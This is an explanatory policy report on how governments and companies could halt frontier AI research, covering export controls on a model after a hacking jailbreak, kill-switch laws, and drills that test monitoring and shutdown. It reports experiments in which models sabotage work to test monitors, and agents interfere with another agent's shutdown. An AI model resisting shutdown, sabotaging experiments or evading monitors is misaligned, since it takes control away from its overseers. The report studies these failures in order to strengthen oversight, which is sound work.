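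SB 53 can give some legal force to a company's own promises, because a large developer that breaks its published framework may have to pay a penalty. If the framework includes a promise to halt at a certain threshold, California could penalise the company for carrying on. The company could avoid the penalty by removing the promise first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

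As introduced in 2025, a second California bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This would have rewarded safer practices, but it would not have given officials the power to halt research.

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They explicitly exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company's private research agent would be exempt.

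### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has forced a company to withdraw a frontier model by using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was a more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to a limited group of customers.

On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic employees. Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export, called a deemed export, even if nothing leaves the country. The order was the first known use of export controls on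 a particular frontier model.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to separate customers by nationality. Its other models kept working, but companies that had built Fable 5 into their products faced possible interruptions, even if all their staff were American.

The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak that could make Fable 5 help with hacking. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. According to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*, the company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

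Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, helped bring the problem to the government's attention. It adds that officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, and that the company disputed its severity before the order came.

The government then spent about two weeks examining Fable 5 with Anthropic. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve" the model. His statement did not specify the criteria for approval. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July, which was 19 days after the order.

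The episode shows how quickly a government can act when it already has a legal power and a company complies. But export controls govern who may have access to a technology, so the order did not stop Anthropic from training models or using these two models for research. American employees could still have worked with them. As a side effect, the order may have slowed some research by excluding foreign staff.

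The result was almost the opposite of AI Futures' proposed temporary ban, which would stop frontier research but not customer service. To halt automated research, the government would need power over training and internal use, regardless of who is using the model.

### What Congress might pass

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced AI. Developers that refused to comply could not deploy their models. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a model that only the company's staff used.

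Kwon and Casper also point out that the department could request a model's weights only if it knew which company to ask, and it might never learn of a company with a purely internal model. Compulsory registration, as in New York, would partly solve this. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't passed by then.

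The next Congress may be more willing to act. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need at least four Republican votes.

President Trump opposes binding AI rules, though, and overriding a veto would require 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Wiblin's figures, an override would need the support of at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects this to be hard at current levels of concern, unless Congress weakens the rules until they do little good.

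Some narrower measures could have a better chance of becoming law. Wiblin sees signs that supermajorities might support protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, requiring companies to report incidents to Congress, and "kill switches", though he is less sure of these than of measures to prevent the theft of model weights. Congress could also attach AI measures, such as more money for CAISI, to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

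A kill-switch law could require each company to have a working way to shut down its models, or it could let the government order a shutdown. The first kind is less open to abuse and would still be valuable, since OpenAI took ten days to stop one family of models, but it would not make a company use the switch. The second kind would need to define whether "shutdown" covers internal agents and training. Otherwise, officials might again cut off customers while research continued.

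Even without a new law, Congress can hold hearings and make company staff answer under oath. Wiblin suggests asking which models the companies are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished. The answers could include much of what the state summaries leave out. They would also help Congress decide what a later law should require companies to disclose regularly.

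### Preventing abuse of a power to halt

Trump opposes binding rules, but his administration has still restricted a model. It issued the Fable 5 order under a broad existing power, with no public standard for imposing or lifting it. There is no evidence that officials used the order to punish Anthropic or help a competitor, but outsiders had little information to rule that out.

If other public models could find the same flaws, restricting only Anthropic's did little to reduce the danger. As a safeguard, a law could require the government to test comparable models soon after an emergency order and either restrict those that pose the same risk or explain why it has not.

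The government should also have to give its reasons in writing. It may have to keep some of them secret, since publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals use it. One possible solution is in the EU's procedure for fining developers, which lets the Commission show confidential documents to a few outside lawyers and technical experts who work for the accused company and are barred from passing the documents on. US officials could have let such experts examine the evidence against Fable 5 without publishing it.

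A company also needs a chance to respond. The EU gives developers at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings before it fines them, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A 21-day wait would be too slow in an emergency. The whole Fable 5 suspension lasted only 19 days, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face can escalate within hours. A government may therefore sometimes have to act before hearing from the company. It could then hold the hearing within a few days and let a court review the order quickly.

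An expiry date would make this review harder to avoid. If someone outside the Commerce Department had needed to renew the Fable 5 order every seven days or let it lapse, the government would have had to justify it again on 19 and 26 June. The EU's provision on interim measures requires urgency and apparent evidence of a breach, but its weakness is that it sets no time limit of its own.

Halting orders should also exempt the work needed to fix the problem. The Fable 5 order barred all of Anthropic's foreign staff from the model, which could have included people who knew how to repair its safeguards. An order to stop automated research would need to let a company run monitoring, preserve records and test repairs. It should list these exceptions and say who may use them, because a company could otherwise describe much of its ordinary research as repair work.

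## How can a halt be tested before it is needed?

A government can order a halt in a day, but the company then has to carry it out. If nobody has practised, they won't find out whether the halt works until a real emergency.

### Where the time goes

The time a halt takes has four parts. Detection lasts from the start of a problem until someone notices it. Decision then lasts until someone orders a stop, action until the stop commands have run, and confirmation until staff have checked that nothing is still running.

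The progress made before a halt takes effect equals the total delay multiplied by the pace of research. Under the assumptions in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), that pace could reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation. A two-week delay would then allow as much progress as about 20 weeks of research at today's pace. The table gives an invented but plausible breakdown of those two weeks.

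| Part | Delay | Progress let through, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 days | 80 days |
| Decision | 1 day | 10 days |
| Action | 3 days | 30 days |
| Confirmation | 2 days | 20 days |
| Total | 14 days | 140 days, or 20 weeks |

In July 2026 OpenAI took 18 days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to shut down the last model involved, so two weeks is not a pessimistic figure.

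The decision is the easiest part of a halt to shorten with practice, because much of the time it takes is spent working out who may decide. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any staff member who fears an imminent, extreme risk should be able to trigger an initial halt, which a single named contact would carry out. Restarting would be much harder, since the technical team would first have to present a safety case to the board. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), which would remove the human decision in those cases.

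Rehearsal also speeds up action and confirmation, because it exposes expired passwords, out-of-date instructions and jobs missing from the records. It helps less with detection, which depends mainly on monitoring. In the example, halving detection time would save four days, one more than halving the other three parts combined.

An acceleration in research could take far longer to detect than an escaped agent. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data before it published its estimate of the company's pace. If research were moving ten times as fast as today, eleven weeks would bring more progress than two years at today's pace. A halt triggered by the pace of research would therefore need continuously updated measurements, and drills could not substitute for them.

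### Planting faults to test oversight

A developer can measure how well its oversight detects problems by planting some and counting how many are caught. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in a sealed copy of a company's research environment. The company would instruct a model to subvert the work, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, and report the percentage of these actions its systems detected, overall and for each type of task. The paper rates the feasibility as only low to moderate because the copy has to closely resemble the company's own infrastructure.

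Anthropic has published a result of this kind. Axios reports that the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 between one and nine times, and 20 never. Anthropic's headline figure of 50% therefore seems to count an attack as caught if the monitoring caught it in any of the ten runs. If the monitoring has only one chance to catch a real attack, the better guide is the average share caught in a single run, which these counts put between 23% and 47%.

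If a company planted 40 faults and caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 7%, at a 95% confidence level. It would have to plant about 300 and catch them all to lower that limit to 1%. Both estimates assume that the planted faults resemble real ones.

### How long did past defects go unseen?

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose looking back at real defects. A company would randomly sample its AI-produced work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of an agent monitoring a training run. For each item, it would record what kind of human review the item received, how much AI helped with the review, and any defects found later. It would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find, with separate figures for minor and serious defects.

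These reviews cover mistakes that nobody thought to plant, but they can easily make a company's oversight look faster than it is. If a company reviews November's code in early December, every defect found so far took about a month or less to find, and the average leaves out defects that surface in March. A fair comparison would follow each month's work for the same period, such as 90 days, and count the defects that surfaced within it.

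Bodkin and colleagues point out that such reviews lag behind events. They are still useful for planning a halt, because a company whose serious defects typically stay hidden for 60 days knows roughly how far it may have to roll back.

No frontier company appears to have published a full review of this kind. Anthropic did a partial one, calculating that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, but it left out how long those bugs went unnoticed.

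### Stopping and restarting real work

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to systems and has stopped acting. The drill should cover agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what agents do together.

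Suppose a company runs such a drill on 200 research agents without warning the engineer on duty. Beforehand, observers have the agents start 20 harmless tasks on other machines. They then record when the alert arrives, when the engineer orders the stop, when the last process ends and when the agents' credentials stop working. If five of the 20 tasks are still running an hour after the order, the stop has reached only 75% of the delegated work, even if the control panel shows that everything has stopped. The observers also count how many unrelated jobs the stop interrupted.

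The order of the steps matters too. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that stopping an agent can trigger further activity. Many ordinary systems have a backup that starts when the main program stops responding, so engineers would have to disable the backup first. If an essential service depends on the agent, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI systems are confined to data centres. But a successful drill can't show that they are confined, because it covers only the work that the company knows about and still controls.

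Researchers have also begun to test whether models comply with a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that works with any recorded agent session. The tester picks a point in the recording, such as 60% of the way through, gives the agent everything up to that point and asks it to stop. The six versions of the request include a polite "Stop now, please" and a message that a human overseer wants an emergency halt. Varying the point could show whether an agent that complies early in a task still complies near the end.

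Another experiment tested whether agents would interfere with the shutdown of a different agent. Across 17 models, they did so in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. This result from controlled settings does not show that deployed systems would resist a real shutdown, but it is a good reason to design and drill a halt that works without the agents' cooperation.

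A drill should include the people who would have to give the order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable means of stopping the system in about 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, the gap was legal rather than technical. A drill that tested only the software would have missed the legal gap in roughly 64% of the incidents. The sample probably exaggerates how rare a usable stop is, since a system that someone stops in time may never be recorded as an incident.

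In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to develop recommendations for an emergency shutoff for frontier models. He wants ongoing independent checks of its effectiveness, which could mean requiring regular drills. Commercial stop systems need the same scrutiny. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials. The company says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, and a customer could test that claim with a drill.

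### Restoring a saved version

A restoration drill begins once the system has stopped. Engineers load a saved version of a model or codebase, rerun some of its old tests and check that the results match. They measure how long this takes and how much work they have lost.

For example, a company might train a model on 10,000 chips and save it every six hours. An unexpected stop would lose three hours of training on average. If restarting took another two hours, the drill would use 50,000 chip-hours, or $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A company that spends billions on compute could afford that a few times a year. Engineers could avoid most of the loss by saving the model just before the drill, but they would then learn less about an emergency, in which they might have to rely on the last scheduled save or an even older one.

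The company should also practise returning to a version from several weeks earlier, because a fault may have been present in all the recent ones. This is a harder test, since the old model may not work with the current software. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, but GPT-4o was a finished product and its previous version was still available. No one seems to have published results from a drill that restored a frontier training run.

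### Trials of verification equipment

If two countries agreed to halt, each would also have to confirm that the other had stopped. Researchers have published tests of individual tools, such as power sensors, but the larger trials that IFP recommends are still proposals. IFP suggests small prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying what a chip is doing from its readings. Entrants would supply their own hardware, so the prizes could start quickly.

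In its larger competition, teams with small clusters would try to cheat on mock agreements. Judges would examine each team's design before admitting the team. Teams could include national AI institutes as well as companies. The most useful results would be how often a team cheated unnoticed and how often another team raised a false alarm.

IFP envisions a competition using clusters of less than one megawatt, which is enough to run up to about 800 Nvidia H100 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. A site with 100,000 chips is more than a hundred times larger, so a winning method would still need a trial at full scale.

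### What war games have found

War games test people's decisions rather than equipment. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to use them to simulate an intelligence explosion, and several groups already run games about rapid AI progress.

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. In 2024 Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reported lessons from facilitators who had run 43 of its games over four years. Races between players tended to be destabilising, and good outcomes usually needed international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but struggled to make them hold, and players with poor cybersecurity could lose a lead.

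In a RAND exercise published in 2025, people playing senior US officials faced AI-driven cyberattacks of unclear origin. Their response depended heavily on whether they blamed terrorists, a foreign state or an AI system acting on its own. This suggests that identifying the cause could delay a decision long after someone has detected the attack. *Responding to the Unknown* describes a similar exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company and then saw signs of foreign interference.

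The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. The exercises helped shape the scenario, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

A game provides very little evidence about how fast AI will progress, because its designers choose the speed. If the rules make research ten times faster and the players are overwhelmed, the result shows only that they could not cope under those rules. Players also risk nothing by stopping an imaginary training run, while a real executive might lose billions of dollars. Games are better at exposing practical gaps, such as two officials who each think the other has the authority to act.

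AI companies hold exercises too. OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI has not published what its teams learned.

| Test | What is public |
|---|---|
| Planted faults | Anthropic's results on 40 simulated attacks |
| Reviews of past defects | A proposal, and partial figures from Anthropic |
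| Requests to stop | Experiments in controlled settings |
| Live drills on research agents | Proposals |
| Restoration of a frontier training run | No drill results |
| Verification equipment | Tests of single tools; competitions are proposals |
| War games | Organisers' accounts of what players did |

### Emergency shutdown at nuclear reactors

Nuclear operators routinely test their emergency shutdown systems. In a boiling-water reactor, the system drives control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. Standard US specifications originally required operators to time a sample of the rods after every 120 days of operation, and later extended the interval to 200 days. A rod that takes more than seven seconds to go almost all the way in counts as out of service. The operators measure the rod's movement, and an AI company should likewise measure whether the work has stopped rather than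 whether the command was sent.

Real emergency shutdowns are much rarer than tests. US reactors now average fewer than one unplanned emergency shutdown a year, and the regulator pays closer attention to a reactor that has more than three in 7,000 hours of operation. An AI company could track unplanned halts in the same way, although a strict limit might discourage staff from stopping a run.

Shutdowns need checking even when they seem to have worked. On 25 February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, and an operator stopped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators found that the automatic system had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment. The regulator afterwards told plants not to restart after an unplanned shutdown until they had found its cause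 and checked how the safety equipment had performed.

The comparison with reactors is limited because a reactor stays in one building and its shutdown system rarely changes, whereas a research agent can have copies in several clusters and get new tools every week. A test from 120 days ago would be weak evidence that a company could stop its agents today.

### Trading halts on stock exchanges

US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the rest of the day. These rules and their predecessors, which date from 1988, have stopped the market on only five days, one in 1997 and four in March 2020. Halts in single stocks are far more common, with 1,278 in 471 stocks and funds on 24 August 2015 alone.

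The market-wide halt needs almost no decision time, because the exchanges have agreed in advance on the fall in the share index that triggers it, and everyone can see when that happens. AI research has no measure as clear as a share index, but the same approach could work for simple events, such as an agent reaching a forbidden network. Restarting after fifteen minutes would work less well for AI research, because a pause that may calm frightened traders will not repair a faulty model.

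The market-wide trading halt went unused from 1997 to 2020, so exchanges could not rely on real events for practice. They now hold industry-wide tests, and certain trading firms must take part at least once a year. AI companies could hold similar joint drills, particularly if they share cloud providers or have promised to pause together.

A badly chosen trigger can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the market and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers blamed traders who hurried to sell before the next halt locked them in. An AI company close to a capability limit that would trigger a halt might hurry to finish a training run, so a joint drill should also cover the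 days before the halt.
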